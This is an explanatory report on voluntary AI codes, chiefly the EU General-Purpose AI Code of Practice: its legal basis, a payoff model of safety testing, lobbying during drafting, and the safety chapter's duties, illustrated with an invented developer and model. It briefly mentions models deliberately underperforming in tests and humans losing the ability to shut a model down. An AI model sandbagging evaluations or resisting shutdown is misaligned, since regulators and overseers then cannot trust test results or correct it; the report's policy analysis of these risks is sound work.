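# Voluntary codes of practice for advanced AI: what they can and cannot achieve

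## What a voluntary code is and how to judge one

A voluntary code of practice is a written set of commitments that companies choose to sign. Industries from banking to chemicals have had such codes for decades, and since 2023 governments have asked developers of advanced AI for similar commitments. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU code) differs from most of these because it is backed by a statute, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which binds developers whether or not they sign the code.

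### The duties behind the EU code

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission, the EU's executive, states in its *General FAQ* that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video.

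The Act places its duties on the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation ready for regulators and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model belongs to the Act's most advanced class.

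The Act's name for that class is models with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs there once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others of equivalent capability or impact. Article 55 then requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses
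- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties are broad. The requirement that a company "assess and mitigate" systemic risks does not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act relies heavily on codes and technical standards to turn such requirements into concrete obligations.

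### Policies, pledges, codes, standards and laws

People use "voluntary commitment" to mean several different things. It helps to sort them by who wrote them and what a company risks by breaking them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company, which can also rewrite it | Bad publicity |
| Pledge to a government | Companies and officials, by negotiation | Bad publicity and political pressure |
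| Code under a statute | Experts, companies and others, in a process that a public authority oversees | Closer scrutiny, and penalties if the company has also broken the statute |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The company must prove in another way that it obeys the law |
| Law | The legislature | Fines and orders |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are company policies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of governance regimes, points out that developers revise such documents unilaterally and that no institution can use them to delay or withdraw a release. A pledge to a government is made to an outside party. Twenty companies promised, at or after the Seoul summit of May 2024, to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks. Eight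 had not done so when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviewed the record.

A harmonised standard carries more legal weight than a code. If a company meets the standard, regulators presume that it obeys the law unless someone shows otherwise. A code gives no such "presumption of conformity", as the EU's legislators confirmed in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act.

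EU lawyers also distinguish self-regulation from co-regulation. The European Parliament, Council and Commission defined both in their *Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making* (2003), which a 2016 agreement replaced. In self-regulation, companies or associations adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". In co-regulation, a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties with achieving them. *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), on audiovisual media, added that co-regulation should allow the state to intervene when a scheme misses its objectives. Company policies are closest to self-regulation, and the EU code is co-regulation. Pledges to governments fall between the two, because officials help to write them but no statute sets their aims.

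### Why governments ask and companies agree

The official reasons for using codes, set out in the 2003 agreement, are that they are quick and flexible, reduce the legislature's workload, and draw on the experience of people who know the sector. The last reason probably matters most for AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that regulators who cannot tell how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient, and that developers themselves struggle to predict failures. A code is also easier to revise than a regulation, which has to pass through Parliament and Council again.

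The same gap in knowledge is also a problem, because it gives companies influence over the rules for their own conduct. The 2003 agreement ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so an AI code would have had trouble meeting that test.

One reason companies sign is reputation. Customers can rarely judge a model's safety for themselves, and a signature is at least a visible sign of care. Another reason is legal certainty. The Commission tells providers, on its page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that signing will mean less paperwork and more certainty than proving compliance by other methods. Companies may also hope to avoid stricter rules. Between 2009 and 2011, mobile phone manufacturers agreed with the Commission to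 standardise charger sockets. The Commission got this deal by openly threatening to legislate, according to the Penguin Companion to EU.

Another reason is that a developer may be willing to take more care as long as its rivals do the same.

### Two developers and a costly test

Suppose developers A and B are about to release competing models, and a thorough safety test would take each of them several weeks and cost money. The table gives their profits in millions of euros. All the numbers are invented.

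| | B runs the test | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the test** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| **A skips the test** | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

If only one developer skips the test, it reaches the market early and takes customers from the other. If both skip it, neither gains a lead, and both risk an accident that would frighten customers away.

If B tests, A earns 60 by skipping and 50 by testing. If B skips, A earns 40 by skipping and 30 by testing. A earns 10 more by skipping in either case, and B faces the same choice. So both skip and earn 40, although each would earn 50 if both tested. Trust does not solve this collective action problem, because A gains 10 by skipping even if it is certain that B will test. A signed promise to test does not change the payoffs in the table if breaking it has no consequences.

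Now add a penalty. If p is the chance that someone detects a skipped test and F is the fine, the expected penalty is p × F, and skipping pays only while p × F is less than 10. Take a fine of 40:

- With a 10% chance of detection the expected penalty is 4. Skipping still wins, by 56 to 50 if the other developer tests.
- With a 25% chance it is 10, and the developer is indifferent.
- With a 30% chance it is 12. Testing now wins by 50 to 48 if the other developer tests, and by 30 to 28 if the other skips.

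A regulator that can detect only one breach in ten would need a fine above 100 to get the same result. Under the AI Act's ceiling, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of at most €300 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €30 million. If a few weeks' lead over a rival is worth more than that, the fine alone will not deter the developer.

If the penalty falls only on signatories, A and B face the same dilemma over signing that they faced over testing, because each does better by staying out whatever the other does. Suppose A signs and B does not, with the 30% chance of detection. A tests and earns 30, but would have earned 40 by staying out. B skips testing and earns 60, compared with 50 if it had signed and tested.

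One solution is a legal backstop, a binding duty (or a credible threat of one) that also covers companies that refuse to sign. Another is a promise that takes effect only when both developers have signed. Each developer would then get 50 if B signed, but only 40 if B refused, because both would skip the test.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled this kind of conditional promise. Simulated developers raced in pairs and could agree beforehand to act safely, but the agreement took effect only if both accepted. Developers that broke it were punished with slower development, while those that had refused to agree could take risks freely. Where individual and collective interests conflicted, this produced more safety than punishment without prior agreements. It also avoided suppressing risk-taking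 where the danger was low and everyone gained from speed. These results come from a model and depend on somebody being able to see and punish a broken promise.

My table's equivalent of that low-danger case would be one where both developers earn more when both skip. 

The example assumes that both lose when both skip, which is not always true. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The pair is therefore worse off never choosing safety only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Neither model includes harm to outsiders, which would justify caution at lower levels of risk.

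Real developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so fear of retaliation or of a shared disaster can partly substitute for a fine. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally capable firms both pause while their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle. They race once their capabilities pass that point, even though restraint would matter most there.

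### Five questions for every code

The example suggests five questions to ask about any code: who wrote it, how precise it is, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and what changed compared with having no code.

Who writes a code matters because the companies that know the most also have the most to lose from a demanding text. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, and civil society, academics and other experts may support the work. Industry involvement is not a defect in itself, since measures work better, according to the 2018 directive, when the companies concerned actively support them. A code's authorship should be judged by whether people without a commercial stake could change the text.

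The more precise a commitment is, the easier it is to tell whether a company has broken it. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "test appropriately", but it is easy to check whether it ran a named test before release and published the result within thirty days, as promised. Askell and colleagues add that vague agreements leave rivals unsure whether anyone has defected, and so unsure when to respond. The drawback of precision is that a named test may be out of date within a year.

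The value of p in the example depends on who checks compliance. Companies may report on themselves, or an auditor or public authority may inspect them. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four governance scenarios, partly because a company's assurances mean little without a trusted outside verifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who think third-party auditing could strengthen risk management.

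F is the consequence of a breach, which can be a fine, exclusion from the scheme or a new law. The 2018 directive calls a legislative backstop important to the success of codes. Askell and colleagues similarly suggest that the US nuclear industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than the chemical industry's because a government regulator can impose sanctions in the nuclear industry.

### Keeping a promise and reducing a risk

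The hardest question is what the code changed. A record of compliance shows whether signatories did what they said they would do, but not whether the risk is lower than it would have been without the code. For example, a developer can publish a safety framework on time but set its danger thresholds so high that no model will ever reach them. A developer that misses every reporting deadline can still fix a serious flaw that its staff looked for only because of the code.

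Article 56 reflects this distinction by directing the AI Office to aim for reports on both the measures participants take and their outcomes. Measures are easy to count, but judging the code's effect on outcomes requires a comparison with companies that did not sign. Suppose signatories average ten serious incidents a year before signing and six afterwards, while other companies go from ten to seven over the same period because everyone's filters improved. The better estimate is then that the code prevented one incident a year, rather than four.

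If every company has signed the code, there are no non-signatories to compare them with. The next best evidence is a series of measurements from before and after they signed. If incidents were already falling by one a year and kept falling at that rate, the code probably made little difference.

Both methods can mislead. Careful companies may be the most likely to sign, which would make the code look more effective than it is. Non-signatories may also copy its practices, which would hide some of its effect. In the EU, the Act binds non-signatories too, so comparing them with signatories measures only what signing adds to the law. More capable models may cause more incidents even while a code prevents some. The disasters that worry governments most are so rare that several years without one would be very weak evidence that a code works.

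Most of the available evidence will therefore be about intermediate steps, such as how many tests a developer runs before release, how many flaws it fixes as a result, and how quickly it reports an incident. Even these measures must be compared with what the developer did before it signed. If it already ran the same tests the year before, it has kept its promise, but the code has not made its models any safer.

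## How the EU code for general-purpose AI was drafted

Article 56 of the AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code but left the method largely to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. The Office appointed thirteen outside experts to write the code and invited academics, campaign groups, copyright holders and other companies to comment on their drafts, rather than negotiating a text with the developers alone.

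### The chairs, the plenary and the timetable

The thirteen experts, five chairs and eight vice-chairs, were divided among four working groups. The group on transparency and copyright wrote rules for every provider of a general-purpose model. The other three, on risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, wrote rules only for models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. The AI Office chose all thirteen partly for their independence, "including absence of financial interests", according to the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

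Everyone else took part through a plenary, which first met online on 30 September 2024. It had nearly 1,000 attendees, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). That figure seems to count individuals, since the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Participants could comment during working group meetings, and the Commission planned to give them two weeks to comment in writing.

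| Text | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None |

The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They had planned to publish the third draft in mid-February, but it came out late, leaving them seven weeks to finish by 2 May. They missed that deadline by ten weeks. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the final text came three weeks before the Act's duties took effect. The delay mattered less because the Commission could not enforce those duties for another year.

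### Separate meetings and the last draft

Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024, before a first draft existed. The Commission justified this by saying that the code was mainly addressed to these companies under Article 56. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the AI Office promised to send minutes to the whole plenary. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and a working group of the European Parliament.

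Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed insiders and analysed company lobby papers to investigate these arrangements for their report *Coded for Privileged Access*, published on 30 April 2025. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the developers' workshops. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and the report's sources said the promised minutes never reached them.

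In the working group meetings, those organisations had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where other participants voted on them. The AI Office usually took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, and they could react to speakers only with emojis. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, the organisers were telling them that only minor changes were possible.

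Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of the people they quote, some anonymously, were unhappy with the process. But the main finding does not depend on anonymous sources, because the Commission itself had announced the separate workshops. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend.

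The two sides also disagree about how much participants could speak in the plenary. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) mentions verbal feedback and questions to the chairs at the November meetings, while the campaigners describe a muted audience. Both accounts may be right, since participants could apply for speaking slots, although the campaigners complain that the deadline for applying sometimes fell before the document was available.

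The plenary received no further draft to comment on after 30 March, but some developers apparently saw a later version. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had met the Commission bilaterally and had "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission and retired that year, so he was well placed to hear of this. But the article does not name the companies or cite a document, so the allegation should carry less weight than the undisputed facts about the workshops.

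The campaigners also objected to the three organisations the AI Office had hired to help run the process. Wavestone, a French consultancy, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera, another consultancy, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. The third was CEPS, a think tank whose paying members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the two consultancies. Insiders said that the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given the contractors a chance to favour their clients. The report gives no example of a slanted summary, and a professor of public management consulted for it said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

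### Independent outside evaluation

Unequal access matters most if it changed the text. Readers can check whether it did because the drafts are public, and the chairs explain many of their changes in boxes in the second draft.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for developers of the most advanced models to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or other appropriate evaluators. The chairs had not decided which evaluators counted as appropriate, and asked participants for their views.

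The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) narrowed this duty. A developer needed outside assessors only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the necessary expertise or information. A developer that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could do the assessment itself and explain why. A developer that did use outside assessors could reject their conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in its model report, the document on risks and safeguards that it would send to the AI Office.

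The chairs wrote that developers had called the market for assessors immature and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. The same fear of pre-approval led the chairs to move the deadline for the model report from before release in the first draft to the day of release in the second.

The third draft moved back towards the critics' position by making it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed these changes but thought the draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted" overall. Industry bodies still found the requirement for outside assessment "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the think tank interface (2025) called the issue "fiercely contested".

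The final text requires independent evaluation, with two exemptions described in the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption is narrower than in the second draft, which allowed comparison with any model with systemic risk on the EU market. Developers gained exemptions that were not in the first draft, but they did not get the voluntary arrangement that some had asked for.

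### The list of risks

The first draft named six systemic risks that every signatory would have to address:

- cyber attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over powerful models
- automated AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

The second draft merged automated research into "loss of human oversight", which left five risks. It also added a list of further risks, including privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material, that signatories promised only to consider. Corporate Europe Observatory says this second tier weakened the code. For privacy, it arguably strengthened the code, since the first draft had said only that signatories "may" identify such risks.

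The third draft weakened the list by moving discrimination from the compulsory tier to the optional one. The campaigners obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft had both asked member states for this change, in identical wording. The shared wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that their papers caused the change, because the Commission was also under pressure from others. At a summit in Paris that February, US Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

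There was also a legal argument for the move, although the Act's definition of systemic risk did not oblige the chairs to drop discrimination. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate in hiring or welfare decisions. But the definition also expressly covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and a model that thousands of employers use could spread one bias more widely than any earlier program.

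Some of the politicians who had written the Act thought the change betrayed it. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Virkkunen. Fortune (2025) reported on 26 March that lawmakers feared the EU was giving way to US technology companies and the Trump administration. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, was among those who resisted the removal, but they did not reverse it. The final text requires developers to assess four risks. Discrimination is not one of them, although developers must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

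### Public disclosure

In the first draft, signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. They could remove details that would increase systemic risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

Developers told the chairs that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In the second draft, the chairs wrote that they had "eased disclosure requirements" in response by allowing companies to redact commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words. The main change was that developers could now publish "similar documents" instead of model reports, such as the model cards that most leading developers already released, which made the commitment easier to keep without doing anything new.

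The second draft was stricter in one respect, because it attached performance indicators to many promises. For example, developers were to publish model reports within five days of release and give outside researchers access to released models within thirty days of a request. Outsiders could easily have checked whether developers met either deadline. The chairs called these indicators preliminary and removed all of them in the third draft, saying they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

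The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a member of three working groups, objected that the third draft "dramatically limits transparency requirements". It complained that the rules on model documentation would require developers to disclose little more than contact details. The final safety chapter requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Of the provisions traced here, the one on disclosing safety reports has the clearest link between a request by developers and a weaker duty, because the chairs recorded the request themselves.

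### Copyright

EU law allows companies to copy and analyse material on the web unless the copyright holder has opted out. One way to opt out is a robots.txt file, which lists pages that web crawlers should not visit. All three drafts required signatories to obey these files. The arguments were mostly about data that developers get from other companies, pirated material and what the public could find out.

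The rule on third-party data changed most. In the first draft, a developer would carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset. The second draft specified that the developer would seek assurances from the supplier, examine whether they were plausible and, if they were insufficient, check random samples of the data. Google and Microsoft complained in their lobby papers that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft required only reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. The final text has no such check, as the law firm William Fry points out, although copyright law still applies to the data.

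The rule on piracy became narrower and more precise. The second draft excluded "widely known" piracy websites from crawling, a phrase open to dispute. The third covered only sites that courts or public authorities in Europe had recognised as pirate sites, which a regulator can check against a list. Rättighetsalliansen, which represents Swedish copyright holders, objected in its *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that courts are slow and pirate sites numerous, so developers could use any pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one.

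The second draft also required developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy. The third only "encouraged" them to do so, and the final copyright chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), keeps that wording. The introductory note by Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the section as a "simplified and clearer" version of the earlier ones but does not mention that publication had become optional.

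Not every change favoured the developers. The first draft only encouraged them to accept complaints from copyright holders, while the third required them to, including the small companies that the second had exempted. But the complaints could now concern only breaches of the code, and no longer the unauthorised use of a particular book or song. The third draft also kept a ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model", except for open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the loss when it reports that this ban became a promise of reasonable efforts. That promise replaced a separate one to make "best efforts" to stop models from reproducing works they had memorised.

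### The case for listening to developers

Developers did not think they had too much influence. At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" them. In a lobby paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that its requirements went beyond the Act. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

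The complaint about the Act was strongest on disclosure, because Article 55 does not require developers to publish anything about their safety work. It was weaker on outside evaluation. Although Article 55 does not mention independent assessors, the chairs relied on Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to "internal or independent external testing".

It is reasonable to give the companies that must apply a code a larger say than everyone else, because they know which tests are practical and which requirements are ambiguous. For instance, developers pointed out that there was no clear standard for estimating how much computing a training run would use, and the chairs amended the second draft to refer to best practice and official guidance. The Act also gives developers a more direct role than campaigners, whose participation it permits but does not require. Jimmy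 Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners' investigation that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise" for this reason.

Developers could also refuse to sign, and a code without signatories would have embarrassed the Commission. This gave them leverage regardless of the quality of their arguments. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that the Commission had made matters worse by treating signatures as the measure of success. Meta had already announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, so concessions were unlikely to win it over.

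The Commission could also make the code generally valid across the EU by a legal act, whether or not companies signed it. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it not to underuse this leverage. A credible threat to use that power would have reduced the bargaining power companies gained from withholding their signatures. The threat of legislation had similarly led phone manufacturers to agree on chargers.

### What broad participation achieved

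The wide consultation improved the drafting. Respondents noticed that two parts of the first draft contradicted each other on whether developers had to report near misses. They also asked what made an outside assessor "qualified", and the second draft added criteria for expertise, information security and independence. But most of this feedback came from written comments, which the chairs could have collected without a plenary of 1,000 people.

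The consultation did less for the code's legitimacy. The chairs could point to hundreds of submissions and, in the second draft, to published reasons for their changes, a fuller record than most lobbying leaves. But Reporters Without Borders walked out, and the writers' council complained to Virkkunen of a "rushed procedure". Some groups that stayed told the campaigners they felt trapped, because taking part implied approval of the text, while leaving might have made it weaker. An invitation to comment raises expectations, and people who find that others have better access may trust the result less than if nobody had asked them.

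Most of the leading Western developers eventually signed the code. Their own workshops, the weaker duties and the promise of legal certainty are more likely reasons than the plenary, which probably had little effect.

Hundreds of organisations spent most of a year on the drafting, and many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow its four working groups. Yet the safety chapter's chairs said, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter's obligations. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

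The code also lost precision, which is harder to blame on broad participation. Campaigners and copyright holders mostly asked for firmer duties, and the best-documented requests for looser ones came from the developers. Participants did not have equal access to the process when the text changed most. The AI Office could have held a civil society workshop before the second draft, circulated the minutes it had promised and shown the whole plenary the last version for a week or two. That would have been a small extra delay for a text that was already ten weeks late.

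## What the EU code asks of the most advanced models

The final code has three chapters. Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. The transparency chapter requires a provider to record how it built its model, what data it used and how much energy and computing power it needed. The provider must keep the record for ten years and normally has 14 days to answer further questions from companies that build on the model, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide to the text by the law firm Freshfields. The copyright chapter requires a written policy, crawlers that respect opt-outs, safeguards against reproducing protected works and a complaints procedure. The third chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald,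 Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, with appendices on how to meet them.

An invented example shows how the commitments fit together. Norda, a developer that has signed the code, is training a model called Heron and plans to release it on 1 June 2027. The deadlines below follow from the chapter, but the events and test results are made up.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What Norda writes | What the AI Office receives |
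|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Norda expects Heron to pass 10^25 operations | Notification to the Commission | The notification |
| 1 March | Last day to approve the safety framework | Safety framework | Full copy by 8 March |
| March and April | Short tests during training | Internal records | Nothing, unless it asks |
| Late April and May | Full risk assessment | Draft model report | Nothing yet |
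| 1 June | Release | Model report | Full copy by the time of release |
| 6 September | Norda learns of a break-in involving Heron | Incident report | First version by 11 September |
| 1 December | Six months since release | Updated model report | The update |

### The framework and the first tests

Commitment 1 is to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. In the framework, Norda must describe its risk levels, the safeguards it would need at each level and the points in training at which it will run tests. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. If a government or another outsider influences whether Norda goes ahead with a model, the framework must explain how. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample framework that follows these requirements.

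Norda has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. For Heron, the four-week deadline comes first, so the AI Office sees the framework almost three months before release.

Norda must review the framework at least once a year after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. In each review it lists each time it did not follow its own rules, and why. This list would be very useful to a regulator, but Norda only has to send the AI Office the framework and its updates.

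During training, Norda runs what the chapter calls "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automatic and need not meet the standards for a full assessment. Norda chooses when to run them. Suppose it runs them each time the computing power used to train Heron doubles, and that in one test the model tries to break into 20 simulated company networks. In mid-March, Heron gets into 3 of them. Norda records the result and continues training.

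### Identifying and analysing the risks

Under Commitment 2, Norda lists the systemic risks that Heron might pose. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

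Norda must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include privacy, discrimination, the concentration of power, and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. But Norda decides which of these to treat as systemic, and it can drop a risk if it concludes, for instance, that weaker models pose the same one. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that fundamental rights barely feature in the four compulsory risks, except under manipulation. A developer that doesn't look hard for threats to those rights can therefore spend most of its effort on other risks.

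Norda writes scenarios for each risk on its list. In one scenario for Heron, a criminal gang uses the model to break into a company that supplies software to hospitals.

Commitment 3 is to analyse each risk. Norda gathers information from outside the company, tests the model, works out how it could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. After release, Norda monitors how people use the model. The test results must be accurate, reproducible by others, and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Testers must guard against the model deliberately underperforming and use at least the skills and tools that a likely attacker would have, which can change the results a lot. When Norda's testers retrain Heron for hacking and give it standard hacking tools, it breaks into 9 of the 20 networks.

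The last step, estimating the risk, can be much less exact, because the chapter accepts a one-word rating such as "moderate" as well as a probability distribution.

This freedom makes it hard to compare developers. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. It also found that they pay less consistent attention to special arrangements, such as trusted access programmes, which may change a model's risks. If Norda gives vetted security firms a version of Heron with fewer safeguards, its tests of the ordinary version will be a poor guide to what those firms could do with theirs.

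### When a developer can skip outside evaluation

Besides running its own tests, Norda must have independent outside evaluators test Heron for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must not depend on Norda financially or operationally, or answer to its management. Norda must give them enough access, computing power and time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

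A developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator is exempt only if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its model report why no outsider tested the model. A call and a test of the suggested lengths would together take about eight weeks, so Norda has to start looking in March, before it finishes training Heron.

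A developer might offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office could make this harder by saying who is qualified, since the developer could then less easily reject every applicant. The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The chapter leaves open, for example, what share of an evaluator's income may come from one developer.

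The exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one has several conditions. Suppose that in autumn Norda wants to release Heron Mini, a smaller model. It can use Heron as its "safe reference model" if:

- Norda completed the full assessment of Heron and judged its risks acceptable
- the AI Office has received Heron's model report
- Norda knows enough about how Heron works, which the chapter assumes for a developer's own models
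- there is no other good reason to think Heron's risks are unacceptable

Mini then qualifies if Norda foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than Heron on relevant benchmarks, and it has no known feature that would materially increase the risk. Norda must still assess Mini, but it does not have to get the outside evaluation or publish a summary of the model report. If Mini qualifies for every risk, Norda can also skip the six-monthly updates.

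The rule saves Norda from running much the same test twice. Its weakness is that the AI Office only has to have *received* the report on Heron. If Norda was wrong to judge Heron acceptable, it can carry the mistake over to Mini without any outsider testing the new model. Models on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as reference models even without a full assessment. This exception should matter less each year, since new flagship models will easily outscore them.

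Small differences could also add up. The chapter lets a developer disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and Mini can later become the reference for another model. If five models follow an original one and each scores 2% higher than the model before it, the last scores about 10% higher than the original. A careful developer would notice this, because it still has to assess each model, but the chapter does not require a comparison with the original.

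After release, Norda must give outside researchers free access to Heron, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this too.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

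Commitment 4 gives the developer most of its discretion. For each of the four compulsory risks, Norda must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It must also explain how it uses these tiers to keep the risk acceptable. The chapter does not specify where any tier should begin or how much risk is too much.

Under Norda's framework, a model reaches the second tier for cyber attacks when it can break into 10 of the 20 networks. Norda promised to release a model in this tier only with filters on hacking requests, and to let only vetted customers use it for security work. The chapter also requires a safety margin, so Norda applies the tier from 8 networks. Heron broke into 9, so it needs these safeguards.

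A rival could have set the same tier at 15 networks. With the same margin of two, it would have released a model that matched Heron's score, but without the filters or the vetting. Both developers would have followed the chapter, provided they could justify where they set the tier.

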